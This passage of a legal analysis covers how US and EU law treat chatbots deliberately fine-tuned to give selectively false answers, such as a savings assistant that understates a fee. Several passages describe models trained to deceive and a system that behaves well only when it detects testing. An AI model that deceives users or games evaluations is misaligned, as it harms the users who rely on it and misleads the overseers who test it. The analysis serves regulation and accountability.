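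A host can lose Section 230 protection by working too closely with the people who upload. EZ Lynk ran a kind of app store for software that changes how a car performs, and some of that software disabled emission controls. In 2025, a federal appeals court let the US government's case proceed because EZ Lynk had allegedly recruited and collaborated with the makers of the unlawful software. Goldman worries in *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions* that this description could fit any app store, since all app stores help developers make compatible products. A repository that gives every user the same technical instructions should be safer than one that helps a particular fine-tuner hide a false fee.

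A store of user-made chatbots has a weaker claim to immunity than a repository if it also runs the model. In the Pennsylvania case against Character Technologies, the label "Doctor of psychiatry" would normally count as a user's content. But the company's own system generated the invalid licence number during the conversation, so the company would have more difficulty blaming the user for it. The same problem could affect a base-model provider that runs customers' fine-tuned models on its own servers, as OpenAI did in the Stuttgart experiment. OpenAI's best argument is that its system only repeated the false fee and, unlike Meta's advertising tool, added no falsehoods.

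Immunity has also become less useful to hosts because the Ninth Circuit held in August 2026 that Meta could not immediately appeal a decision denying it Section 230 protection. In *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, Cope (2026) warns that services may now have to go through long, expensive lawsuits before they can win. A small repository might therefore settle a claim it would eventually have defeated.

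### Bills to exclude AI

In 2023, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, which would have removed Section 230 immunity for claims involving a service's use or provision of generative AI. Senator Ted Cruz objected, which blocked the bill in the Senate, and Congress does not appear to have passed any similar bill by early December 2026. Brown argues that a blanket exclusion would be a mistake because responsibility depends on the type of application, its safeguards and what the user asked for.

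Such a law would make little difference to a company that trained its own chatbot to mislead, since that company probably has no immunity anyway, but it could greatly affect a store that runs chatbots other people have altered.

### Whether a chatbot's output is protected speech

The Supreme Court has not decided whether the First Amendment protects a chatbot's answers, and the judge in *Garcia* declined at an early stage to hold that they were speech. The main precedent, *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), concerned Florida and Texas laws that limited how social media companies could remove or rank posts. The Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws might cover, but the majority said that a platform engages in expression when it compiles other people's posts according to its own standards.

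*Moody* left open whether the First Amendment protects an algorithm that responds only to users' behaviour. In August 2026, a federal judge in California held that feeds based on users' own activity are not the platforms' speech. He compared these feeds to a mirror that shows users their own interests, according to Crowell & Moring. The case is on appeal.

A chatbot fits neither description well, because it composes text instead of arranging posts. A developer can argue that its training choices shape the answers. Opponents can reply that nobody at the company chose any particular sentence, but they can't say this if someone deliberately trained the chatbot to give a false answer.

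Two pending cases may clarify the law. xAI is challenging a Minnesota law against AI tools that create nude images of real people. On September 4, 2026, a judge refused to suspend the law but left the constitutional questions for later, according to Gizmodo's *xAI Loses Legal Battle Against Minnesota Nudification Law, War Rages On*. In one of the lawsuits over the Florida State University shooting, a victim's widow argues that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI's conduct (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

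A company that defends a chatbot's answer as its own protected speech risks weakening its argument under Section 230 that somebody else provided the answer. The Third Circuit used this reasoning against TikTok. EFF replies that a publisher's choices about other people's posts can qualify for both protections. That reply works for a host that selects chatbots for its store, but not for a deployer whose own system wrote the answer.

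### Fraud, advertising and political falsehoods

Even if chatbot output is speech, the First Amendment does not protect fraud. In *Illinois v. Telemarketing Associates* (2003), fundraisers kept 85 cents of every dollar donated for veterans while allegedly telling donors that much more would reach the charity. The Supreme Court unanimously let the state's fraud case proceed. A company that knowingly trained its chatbot to understate a fee would have no better constitutional defence than the fundraisers did.

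Under *Central Hudson* (1980), the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial speech, even if the speaker did not mean to mislead. The saver therefore does not need to prove fraud to overcome a free-speech defence. Commercial speech is, roughly, speech that proposes a sale, and a standard example is a seller's statement about the price of its own product.

If the medicines assistant is free and sells nothing, it is less clearly commercial, and the company could argue that the assistant's answers deserve the same protection as a medical book. That argument is strongest for an honest mistake. It is weak if the company deliberately gave a false answer about a dangerous drug combination, because the Constitution gives little protection to knowing lies that cause physical injury.

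The First Amendment may protect political and historical falsehoods. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made it a crime to lie about receiving military medals. Xavier Alvarez had falsely claimed to hold the Medal of Honor. Under the main opinion, false statements do not lose protection simply because they are false, though lies that cause a recognised legal harm, such as fraud, can. Justice Stephen Breyer, who agreed with the result, warned that the government could suppress truthful speech by punishing false statements about subjects such as history, religion and the social sciences.

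A law that punished a company for training a free chatbot to deny a historical massacre would therefore be vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge. A state could argue that selective deception is more dangerous than a public lie. The main opinion in *Alvarez* relied on other people to expose falsehoods, but they cannot easily rebut what a chatbot tells one user in private. No court appears to have considered that argument.

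The government can still regulate some political falsehoods. In *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018), the Supreme Court said that states may prohibit messages intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures. A chatbot trained to give supporters of one party the wrong election date would be much harder to defend than one trained to praise the other party's record.

Regulators can also target a company's promises to its customers. If a company advertises that historians have checked its history chatbot's answers, but has secretly trained the chatbot to falsify one episode, the advertisement used to sell subscriptions is a checkable statement about a product. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), California's supreme court treated Nike's statements about conditions in its suppliers' factories as commercial speech, even though those conditions were publicly debated. A court could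 likewise penalise the false advertisement without deciding whether the government may punish the chatbot's account of history.

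## What the EU AI Act requires of each party

Most of the US rules described so far apply after a chatbot has given a misleading answer. The European Union's 2024 AI Act also imposes duties on companies before they offer an AI system to the public. It bans deceptive techniques that cause significant harm, and it sets accuracy standards only for systems it classifies as high-risk. It does not require chatbots in general to give true answers.

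### Providers, deployers and models

The Act distinguishes AI models from AI systems. A model becomes part of a system when someone adds other components, such as a chat window. A company that releases a general-purpose AI model, one that can do a wide range of tasks and be built into many systems, is the provider of that model.

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain that a provider develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and offers it under its own name or trademark. A person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority is a deployer, unless the use is personal and non-professional.

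A business that offers a chatbot under its own name is therefore often a provider. If the financial company hires a contractor to fine-tune a general-purpose model and puts the result on its website as its own savings assistant, the company is the provider. It is probably also the deployer, because it uses the assistant to serve customers, and one company can hold both roles. If the company instead subscribes to a finished chatbot that a vendor sells under the vendor's brand, the vendor is the provider and the company is only the deployer. It is less clear who the provider is if the company puts its own logo on the vendor's finished chatbot, because the company did not develop it.

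| Party | Likely role under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Company that trained and released the base model | Provider of a general-purpose AI model |
| Contractor that fine-tunes the model for the financial company | Usually none |
| Stranger who publishes a doctored model | Usually none |
| Financial company that offers the assistant as its own | Provider of an AI system, and probably deployer |
| Financial company that uses a vendor's branded chatbot | Deployer |
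| Cloud service that rents out computing power | Usually none |

The Act therefore imposes few duties on the people most likely to have introduced the falsehood. The contractor offers nothing to the public under its own name, and a stranger who uploads only an altered model has not supplied an AI system. A stranger who publishes a working chatbot is more likely to be covered, because the Act's exemption for free and open-source systems does not extend to banned practices. A pure hobbyist could still argue that "placing on the market" requires a commercial activity.

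The Act covers a company outside the EU if it offers its system there or if people in the EU use the system's output. Research is largely exempt. The Stuttgart researchers could train models to deceive because they never offered the models to the public, but anyone who turned one into a product would lose the exemption.

### Deceptive techniques and hallucinations

Article 5(1)(a) of the Act has applied since February 2, 2025. It bans a practice only if four conditions are all met:

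- Someone places an AI system on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it.
- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. People then take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
- The decision causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

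The ban as originally proposed covered only subliminal techniques, which work outside conscious awareness. The European Parliament sought to add manipulative and deceptive techniques, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. Without that change, the ban would hardly apply to a chatbot that misstates a fee, because the user reads the fee consciously.

The European Commission's guidelines on the ban are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission thinks authorities should read the bans narrowly, since violations interfere most with other people's freedom and carry the highest fines. No court appears to have decided whether a chatbot's false answers can break Article 5(1)(a), so applying it to the two assistants is an inference.

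Both assistants meet the first condition if they serve people in the EU. On the second, the Commission says that deceptive techniques involve "presenting false or misleading information" with the aim or effect of deceiving people and undermining their free choice, and it gives a chatbot as an example. The financial company might argue that a wrong number is bad information rather than a technique. That argument has some merit for a single error, but it is weak if someone trained the assistant to quote the same false fee to everyone who asks.

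The Commission says the ban on "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" may cover systems that deceive people without any human intending it. "Purposefully" could modify both adjectives, but the Commission treats deceptive techniques as a separate category. One of its examples is a system that learns to recognise when it is being evaluated, behaves well during the test and then resumes its bad behaviour. A savings assistant that quoted the true fee only to suspected testers would closely resemble this example.

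The European Commission says that the ban may not cover a generative AI system that hallucinates, or "incidentally" presents false information, given the limits of the technology. This is most likely if the provider has told users about those limits and built in safeguards, and if the system is not meant for or used in a sensitive context such as health, education or elections. The medicines assistant is used in health, so its provider could not rely on this leniency even for a hallucination. The savings assistant's provider might benefit from it after a random error, but not if someone trained the assistant to understate one fee.

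A false answer is harder to classify if a stranger planted it in a public model before the company downloaded the model. The company did not intend it, but it is not a technical flaw either. The company would probably argue that it took appropriate precautions. The Commission expects providers to take "effective and verifiable measures" against reasonably foreseeable harmful behaviour, where those measures are feasible and proportionate. A company would have a poor excuse for never asking its savings assistant about the company's own annuity, since that test takes minutes.

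### Material distortion of behaviour

According to the European Commission, people need to know the available options and their risks and benefits to make an informed decision. Its approach draws on the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, the EU's main law against misleading consumers, which requires only a likely effect on the average consumer's decision. An authority would not need to prove that the false fee changed a particular purchase. If the average person is a poor benchmark, for example because a chatbot tailors its answers to each user, the authority could also look at the effect on specific individuals.

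Both assistants should meet this condition. The cost of an annuity is central to the decision to buy it, and a person who asks whether two drugs are safe together is deciding whether to take them.

The ban does not cover lawful persuasion, and advertising is not unlawful in itself. The Commission describes persuasion as transparent and based on relevant, accurate information. An assistant that openly promotes an affiliate's annuity is probably engaging in lawful persuasion if it quotes the right fee, but not if it quotes a false one.

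### Significant harm

Many cases of selective deception would fail the fourth condition. The European Commission counts physical, psychological, financial and economic harm, and considers how severe and reversible the harm is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Injuries and serious health effects qualify, but bruises and temporary discomfort do not.

The medicines assistant meets this condition if the drug combination is dangerous. Harm only has to be reasonably likely, so an authority that found the false answer in a test could act before a patient relied on it.

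The savings assistant probably meets the condition too. The Commission's example of financial harm is a chatbot that offers fraudulent products. The annuity is a real product, but a $40,000 loss is severe for someone saving for retirement, who may have few working years left to recover it.

The result changes if the loss is small. Suppose the false fee costs 100,000 savers €30 each, or €3 million in total. The Commission treats the number of people affected as relevant, but it also says that the effects on individuals should be "material and significant in each case", which €30 is not. A scheme that takes a little from many people could therefore escape the AI Act's ban, though consumer law has no such threshold. The same problem would arise with the hidden sponsorship that Wu and colleagues tested, where a user overpays for one flight. The ban would be even harder to apply to a chatbot that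 falsifies a historical episode, because its users may never make a decision that harms anyone.

Article 5(1)(b) also bans systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation. Many of the savings assistant's users are older, and the Commission mentions deceptive investment schemes aimed at older people with reduced cognitive capacity. But the false fee would deceive a 40-year-old just as well, and the Commission says Article 5(1)(a) should take precedence in such cases.

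### Article 50 and the duty to disclose AI

Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 has required providers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Providers of generative AI must also mark its output as artificial in a form that machines can detect. Deployers must label deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) and some AI-written text on matters of public interest.

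None of these duties requires a chatbot's answers to be true. The savings assistant could understate the fee without breaking Article 50, as long as it told users at the start of every conversation that it was an AI and marked its answers as AI-generated. The article addresses a different deception, in which a chatbot poses as a person. Megan Garcia alleged this against Character Technologies.

Complying with Article 50 does not protect a provider from the ban on deceptive techniques. The European Commission says that visible notices reduce the risk of deception, but that a chatbot may still distort people's behaviour.

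### When a chatbot must be accurate

Article 15 is the closest the Act comes to a duty of truthfulness. It requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy" and to perform consistently throughout their life. The provider must state the level of accuracy in the instructions for use and take appropriate measures against tampering with the training data or pre-trained components. That description of tampering fits a model doctored by a stranger.

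Article 15 sets no minimum accuracy percentage, so a chatbot could have a high average score and still give false answers about one drug. But the provider also has a separate duty to identify and manage foreseeable risks to health, which should make it difficult to rely on the average alone.

A system can be high-risk in two ways. The first is by serving one of the purposes listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment, credit scoring, and risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance. The savings assistant only answers questions about products, so it is probably not high-risk. It would be high-risk if the company also used it to assess customers' creditworthiness.

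Second, an AI system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that comes under certain EU product-safety laws and needs an outside assessment before sale. One of those laws, the Medical Device Regulation, covers software that its maker intends for medical purposes such as treating or preventing disease. An assistant that checks a patient's own medicines for dangerous combinations could well qualify, while a general reference tool about drugs might not.

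The company therefore has some control over the classification, because much depends on the purpose it gives the product. But a disclaimer in the terms of use may not be enough, because under the AI Act a system's intended purpose also depends on the provider's promotional materials. An advertisement saying "Check whether your medicines are safe together" would count against a company that calls its assistant educational.

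These duties do not apply yet. In July 2026, the EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). They will apply from December 2, 2027, to the uses listed in Annex III and from August 2, 2028, to products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly. A medicines assistant that qualified as a medical device could remain outside Article 15 indefinitely if it launched in 2027 and kept the same design. It is unclear how much retraining would count as a significant change.

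### How Article 25 moves duties along the supply chain

Article 25 determines who must meet the high-risk duties when several companies have worked on a system. Another business becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk.

If a vendor sells a general office chatbot and a medicines company turns it into a drug interaction checker that qualifies as a medical device, the medicines company becomes the provider and takes on the accuracy duties. The vendor is no longer the provider of that system, but it must help the medicines company. The Omnibus specifies that this help includes technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. If the vendor knew that its chatbot gave false answers about a drug, it would have to tell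 the medicines company.

The vendor can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that customers may not turn its chatbot into a high-risk system, so vendors have a reason to include this in their terms.

Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with the suppliers of its models and components, covering the information and technical access it needs. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, unless what they supply is a general-purpose AI model. A company would struggle to get such an agreement from someone who had posted a model online anonymously, which is a good reason not to build a high-risk system on such a model. The Omnibus added fines for breaching the duty to help or the duty to have an agreement.

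None of this affects the savings assistant unless it becomes high-risk.

### Model providers and the one-third threshold

The provider of a general-purpose AI model must document the model, give information to businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe these duties and the partial exemption for open-source models. The Act presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations pose "systemic risk", and their providers must also evaluate them, report serious incidents and protect them against cyberattacks. None of these providers has to guarantee that a model's answers are true.

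A fine-tuner can become a model provider too, but only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, as Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains. The Commission's rough indicator is whether the modification took more than a third of the computing operations used to train the original model.

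A standard approximation shows how far ordinary fine-tuning falls below that level:

Training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the pieces of text it trains on. The factor of 6 comes from the operations per parameter for each token, roughly two to process the token and four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

Take a model with 70 billion parameters that trained on 15 trillion tokens. Its original training took about

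6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations,

so the threshold for a fine-tuner is 2.1 × 10²⁴.

Now suppose someone fine-tunes the model on 3,000 questions and answers about savings products, some of which understate the annuity's fee. Each pair averages 50 tokens, and the model goes through the whole set three times, for a total of 450,000 tokens. The fine-tuning takes about

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (4.5 × 10⁵) ≈ 1.9 × 10¹⁷ operations.

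That is roughly a ten-millionth of the threshold. To reach it, the fine-tuner would have to train the model on 5 trillion tokens.

If a fine-tuner cannot know or estimate how much computing the original training used, substitute thresholds apply. The lower one is a third of 10²³ operations, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. That is still more than 170,000 times the computing the savings example would use.

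The one-third figure is only an "indicative criterion", as WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) notes, so a regulator could in principle disregard it. But the underlying test does not fit selective deception, because it measures how much someone has changed a model and the harm here comes from a very small change. A fine-tuner who wants the model to lie about one fee and stay reliable on everything else will try to leave its general capabilities alone.

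Even a fine-tuner who crossed the threshold would have duties only for the modification, and would not have to make the answers true. The required documentation and summary of training content might still help an investigator find the false examples.

### The timetable after the Digital Omnibus

The Omnibus took effect on July 27, 2026, less than a week before most of the remaining rules were due to apply. The European Parliament and Council said they postponed the high-risk duties because technical standards were late and there were delays in setting up national authorities. They did not change the wording of Article 5(1)(a).

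| Date | Rules that apply from then |
|---|---|
| February 2, 2025 | Ban on deceptive techniques |
| August 2, 2025 | Model-provider duties; fines for banned practices |
| August 2, 2026 | Article 50; fines for model providers |
| December 2, 2026 | Marking of AI output by generative systems on the market before August 2, 2026; new bans on AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or intimate images without consent |
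| December 2, 2027 | High-risk duties for uses listed in Annex III |
| August 2, 2028 | High-risk duties for products such as medical devices |

The Omnibus delayed the Annex III duties by 16 months and the product duties by a year. Until August 2028, the ban on deceptive techniques will therefore be the Act's main protection for someone who asks the medicines assistant about a dangerous drug combination.

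### Fines and enforcement

The maximum fine depends on the type of breach. Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, an online legal reference, lists the limits.

| Breach | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| Banned practices, including deceptive techniques | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover |
| Most other duties of providers and deployers | €15 million or 3% |
| Giving misleading information to authorities | €7.5 million or 1% |
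| Duties of model providers | €15 million or 3% |

The higher figure in each row is normally the limit. If the savings assistant's false fee breaks Article 5, a financial company with a turnover of €1 billion could be fined up to €70 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower figure, so a start-up with a turnover of €20 million could pay at most €1.4 million. The Omnibus extended this concession to somewhat larger firms, but not for banned practices.

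National market surveillance authorities enforce most of the rules on AI systems. They would normally handle the savings assistant if the financial company had built it on another company's model. The Commission's AI Office has exclusive authority over most chatbots whose provider also developed the underlying model, and over AI systems built into very large online platforms or search engines. Grok fits both descriptions. If the medicines assistant is a medical device, a national authority would usually be responsible even if the assistant's provider had also trained the model.

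The AI Office's powers could be very useful in a case of selective deception, because an investigator could look for the false training examples instead of inferring them from the chatbot's answers. Under the Omnibus, the Office can order a company to give it access to an AI system, explain how the system works and keep relevant data. It can also inspect the company's premises, question its staff and impose daily penalties if the company refuses to cooperate.

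Only the Commission enforces the duties of model providers. Those duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not fine companies for breaching them until August 2, 2026, as the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* shows. Since then, it has also been able to evaluate models itself and restrict their sale in the EU.

The AI Act gives users no right to compensation. A user who has lost money or been injured can complain to a market surveillance authority, but any fine goes into public funds. The European Commission notes that providers and deployers may still be liable under other EU or national laws, including the new Product Liability Directive.

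## EU consumer, hosting and product-liability law

Other EU laws fill two gaps in the AI Act. Consumer law prohibits misleading statements to buyers even when the loss is small, and a new product-liability law will let people injured by defective software claim compensation. Hosts are separately exempt from liability until they learn that something they store is illegal.

### The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive

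The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 is the closest EU equivalent to Section 5. Member states implement directives through their own laws, so the financial company would face a national version, such as Italy's Consumer Code. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a proposal to replace the directive, calls it a "general safety net". The directive covers what traders do before, during and after a sale, and it binds traders outside the EU that target EU consumers.

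The parts that matter most for chatbots are:

- **Misleading actions.** A trader gives false information, or presents true information deceptively, about something such as the price, the product's main characteristics or the trader's own motives.
- **Misleading omissions.** A trader leaves out or hides information that the average consumer needs, or does not make a commercial purpose clear.
- **Professional diligence.** A trader falls short of the skill and care that consumers can reasonably expect.

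In each case, the practice must also be likely to change the average consumer's decision about a product. Misstating an annuity's fee easily meets this test, because it gives false price information to someone deciding whether to buy.

The nearest precedent is the EU Court of Justice's 2015 ruling in *UPC Magyarország*. A customer of a Hungarian cable company asked which period his last bill covered. The company gave him the wrong end date, he timed his cancellation to match it, and he then received a bill for the extra weeks. The court held that one wrong answer to one customer can be a misleading practice, even if the mistake was innocent and the customer could have found the right date himself. This reasoning does not depend on whether an employee or a chatbot gave the answer, but the court has not applied it to a chatbot.

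A company also cannot defend itself by showing that it was careful. In *CHS Tour Services* (2013), an Austrian travel agency's brochure said that certain hotels could be booked only through the agency, because the hotels had promised it exclusivity. The hotels broke the promise, which made the brochure false. The Court of Justice held that a misleading statement is unfair even if the trader met the standard of professional diligence. A deployer that unknowingly used a model doctored by a stranger is in much the same position as the travel agency.

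EU law treats the average consumer as reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. *UPC Magyarország* is a good answer to the financial company's likely argument that such a person reads the annuity contract. In *Compass Banca* (2024), a case about loans sold together with insurance, the Court of Justice accepted that cognitive biases can impair even this consumer's decisions. If a trader can foresee that a practice will mainly affect people who are vulnerable because of their age, courts consider the average member of that group instead.

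### Small losses, hidden sponsors and remedies

The directive has no minimum level of harm, so a false fee that costs each saver only €30 is still a misleading action, even if the AI Act's ban does not cover it. An authority also does not have to show that a wrong number is a "technique".

The directive also covers some ways of steering consumers without making a false statement. Since 2022, its list of practices that are always unfair has included showing search results without clearly disclosing paid placement. The related definition of ranking applies whatever technology the trader uses, so the rule could cover a chatbot that recommends sponsored flights, as the models tested by Wu and colleagues did. However, the rule requires an "online search query", and a request made in conversation may not count as one.

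The directive applies less clearly to the medicines assistant, because it mainly covers decisions about whether to buy, pay for or keep a product. A user who decides to take two medicines she already owns together is not clearly making such a decision. Section 5 is broader here, since the FTC also considers how people use what they own. Under the directive, the user could instead argue that she chose this assistant because the company called it reliable, an approach that has some support in Italy.

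National authorities or courts can order a company to stop an infringement. When authorities act jointly across borders, member states must set the maximum fine at 4% or more of the company's turnover in the countries concerned. If the financial company has a turnover of €200 million in those countries, the maximum would be at least €8 million, far below the €70 million possible under the AI Act for a company with a worldwide turnover of €1 billion.

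Unlike the AI Act and Section 5, this directive can also help the saver directly. Since 2022, member states have had to give consumers harmed by unfair practices access to compensation and, where relevant, a price reduction or an end to the contract. Member states can set conditions on these remedies. In Germany, a consumer who wants damages must show that the business acted intentionally or negligently. The saver should be able to show this if the company never tested its assistant with questions about its affiliate's annuity.

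### Italy's cases against DeepSeek, Mistral and NOVA AI

Italy was quick to apply these rules to chatbots. In June 2025 its competition authority, the AGCM, which also enforces consumer law, opened an investigation into the two Chinese companies behind the chatbot DeepSeek. *Delibera 273/25/CONS*, an opinion from Italy's communications regulator, AGCOM, summarises the allegation that DeepSeek had not told users clearly and immediately enough that its models could hallucinate.

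According to the AGCM's decision, DeepSeek replied that it already displayed a notice below the chat box reading "Generated by AI, for reference only", and a similar one within answers on sensitive subjects such as medicine, law and finance. The company offered commitments in September 2025 and expanded them in November. The authority accepted them on December 16 (GALA's *Transparency of information and generative artificial intelligence*) and announced the outcome in January (Reuters' *Italy closes probe into DeepSeek after commitments*, 2026).

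Two similar cases followed, against the French developer Mistral and against the Turkish company behind NOVA AI, an app that gives access to several chatbots. All three cases ended with binding commitments and no finding of infringement, according to the AGCM's *The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on “hallucination” risks* (2026). The companies agreed to put a permanent warning in Italian below the chat window and to give clearer information before users register or pay. DeepSeek also promised to invest in reducing hallucinations, while recognising that current technology cannot eliminate them. NOVA AI agreed to explain that it passes on other chatbots' answers without processing them. The Next Web's *Italy’s antitrust authority closes probes into DeepSeek, Mistral, and Nova AI* reports that the companies had 120 days to comply before they risked fines.

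According to AGCOM's *Delibera 80/26/CONS*, the AGCM's case against NOVA AI treated choosing a chatbot as a commercial decision, even if the chatbot is free. On this view, users who have not been warned make that choice in the mistaken belief that the answers are fully reliable. The case closed without a ruling on the point, but if courts agree, an authority could act against the medicines assistant, or against a subscription chatbot that falsifies one historical episode, without showing that any particular answer led to a purchase.

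However, the commitments would do little against selective deception, because the financial company could display the same permanent warning and go on understating the fee. ECC-Net Italia's *Antitrust launches investigation into DeepSeek over lack of disclosure on hallucinations* reports that DeepSeek answered "Let's talk about something else" when asked about Tiananmen Square in 1989, and that the AGCM regarded this as possible automated censorship. But the measures the AGCM announced concern hallucinations, not subjects that a chatbot avoids.

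### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On November 11, 2026, the European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, which would repeal the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive and turn its contents into a regulation that applies directly in all 27 member states. The rules on misleading actions and omissions would carry over, so the false fee would still be unlawful for the same reasons.

The bigger change would be in enforcement. The Commission could investigate certain widespread infringements itself and fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). A financial company with a worldwide turnover of €1 billion could be fined up to €60 million.

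Article 10 of the proposal would ban online interfaces designed "in a manner that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers". It is debatable whether a chatbot's answers are part of its interface's design, but an authority that could already prove a false statement about price would not need to settle that question.

Article 26 deals with AI agents that make contracts for consumers. If an agent's provider is paid for proposing a contract or has a conflict of interest, the agent would have to disclose this and get the consumer's confirmation, even if the consumer had told it to buy without asking. For example, an agent that booked sponsored flights would have to stop and tell the customer each time. Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) describes this as a duty of loyalty. Dolejš, in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, writes that the rule is meant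 to keep agents from becoming "double agents". Article 26 would not apply to the savings assistant, because the assistant only answers questions and because the article does not cover financial services.

The European Parliament and the member states still have to agree on the text, which would apply 12 months after entering into force. Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues (2026) comment in *Digitalregeln* on a draft due to be fully binding by 2030.

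### The hosting exemption

The Digital Services Act of 2022 is the EU's main law on online intermediaries. Under Article 6, a host is not liable for information a customer stores with it, as long as it does not know the content is illegal. In a claim for damages, it must also be unaware of facts that make the illegality apparent. Once it learns of the problem, it must quickly remove the content or block access. This is the main difference from Section 230, which can protect a host that knows about unlawful content and does nothing. An EU host has no general duty to monitor what it stores, but a court can still order it to end an infringement.

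A model repository has a strong claim to the exemption, because its users supply the files. The repository could not tell from a model's files that the model misleads users about one annuity. A complaint that the model is "unreliable" would probably not end the exemption, because under Article 16 a notice gives a host knowledge only if a diligent host could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. A useful complaint would therefore name the annuity, document its true fee and include several transcripts. The repository might still make the untested argument that the files themselves are lawful, since nobody breaks consumer law until a trader uses the model to sell something.

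A store of user-made chatbots has a weaker claim to the hosting exemption. In *L'Oréal v eBay* (2011), the Court of Justice held that a marketplace loses the exemption if it plays an active role that gives it knowledge of or control over the offers, for example by promoting them or improving their presentation. If the store also runs the model, the exemption may cover the name and instructions that a user wrote, but it is less likely to cover the chatbot's answers, because the user did not ask the store to keep them.

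Marketplaces where consumers buy from traders also lose the exemption from liability under consumer law if the average consumer would believe that the marketplace itself, or a trader under its control, provides the product. A store that sells every chatbot under its own branding risks losing it.

Article 6 fits a company's own chatbot poorly because nobody outside the company supplied the answer. The Munich court that ruled against Google over its AI Overviews rejected a similar argument, that Google was only showing other people's information. Hogan Lovells reports that the European Commission is assessing whether AI agents can be "intermediary services" under the Act, and that Italy's two regulators disagree on this. That classification would hardly matter to a company that trained its assistant to understate a fee, because it would know from the start that the information was false.

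### The new Product Liability Directive

Directive 2024/2853 makes manufacturers pay for certain harm caused by defective products, whether or not they were at fault. It replaces a 1985 directive that left doubt about whether software was a product. The new directive originally covered products placed on the market "after 9 December 2026", but the *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) changed this to "after 8 December", so products placed on the market on 9 December are also covered.

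The 1985 rules still govern older products. But a medicines assistant launched in 2025 could later come under the new directive, because a product substantially modified by a software update counts as a new product.

Member states have until December 9, 2026, to write the directive into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. It is unclear how many will meet the deadline. A user in a country that misses it cannot normally enforce the directive against a private company. She would have to rely on existing national law, which courts must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can. She might also have a claim against the state for its delay.

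### Software, information and defects

The directive counts software as a product, whereas American courts have left that question open. It covers AI systems that people use online without downloading anything, even if they are free, as long as the company supplies them in the course of a commercial activity.

Information, however, is not a product. The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Liability for defective products* (2024) excludes the content of digital files, such as e-books and media files, from the rules. The maker of the medicines assistant would rely on this exclusion and on *KRONE* (2021), decided under the 1985 directive. An Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and a reader who followed the advice had a toxic reaction. The Court of Justice held that the wrong advice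 did not make the newspaper a defective product.

The user has the better argument. The assistant generates an answer from the two drugs she names, whereas a newspaper only prints advice that somebody wrote. According to the preamble, software can cause damage "through its execution", and a manufacturer whose product can develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. It would be odd to hold a company liable for unexpected falsehoods but not for one it had trained into the system. However, no court has yet drawn the line between a chatbot's software and its information.

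A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider how the company presents the product and how people will foreseeably use it. They should also consider whether a product meant to prevent harm, such as a smoke alarm, fails to do so. A tool for checking drug interactions has much the same purpose, and this one fails to warn of a danger. Telling users that its answers may be wrong would not make it safe.

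A general-purpose chatbot that makes a random error about the same drugs is a harder case. The public may expect less of it, and the company could point out that nobody knows how to prevent every hallucination. But the company has a defence only if nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available, whatever the company itself knew, and asking the chatbot a few questions about the drug would have revealed this one.

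### Manufacturers, components and modifications

A manufacturer is anyone who develops a product, has someone else design or make it, or puts their own name on it as if they had made it. The company that offers the medicines assistant is therefore a manufacturer even if a contractor did all the technical work. It would also be a manufacturer if it put its logo on a vendor's finished chatbot, though its status under the AI Act is less clear in that case.

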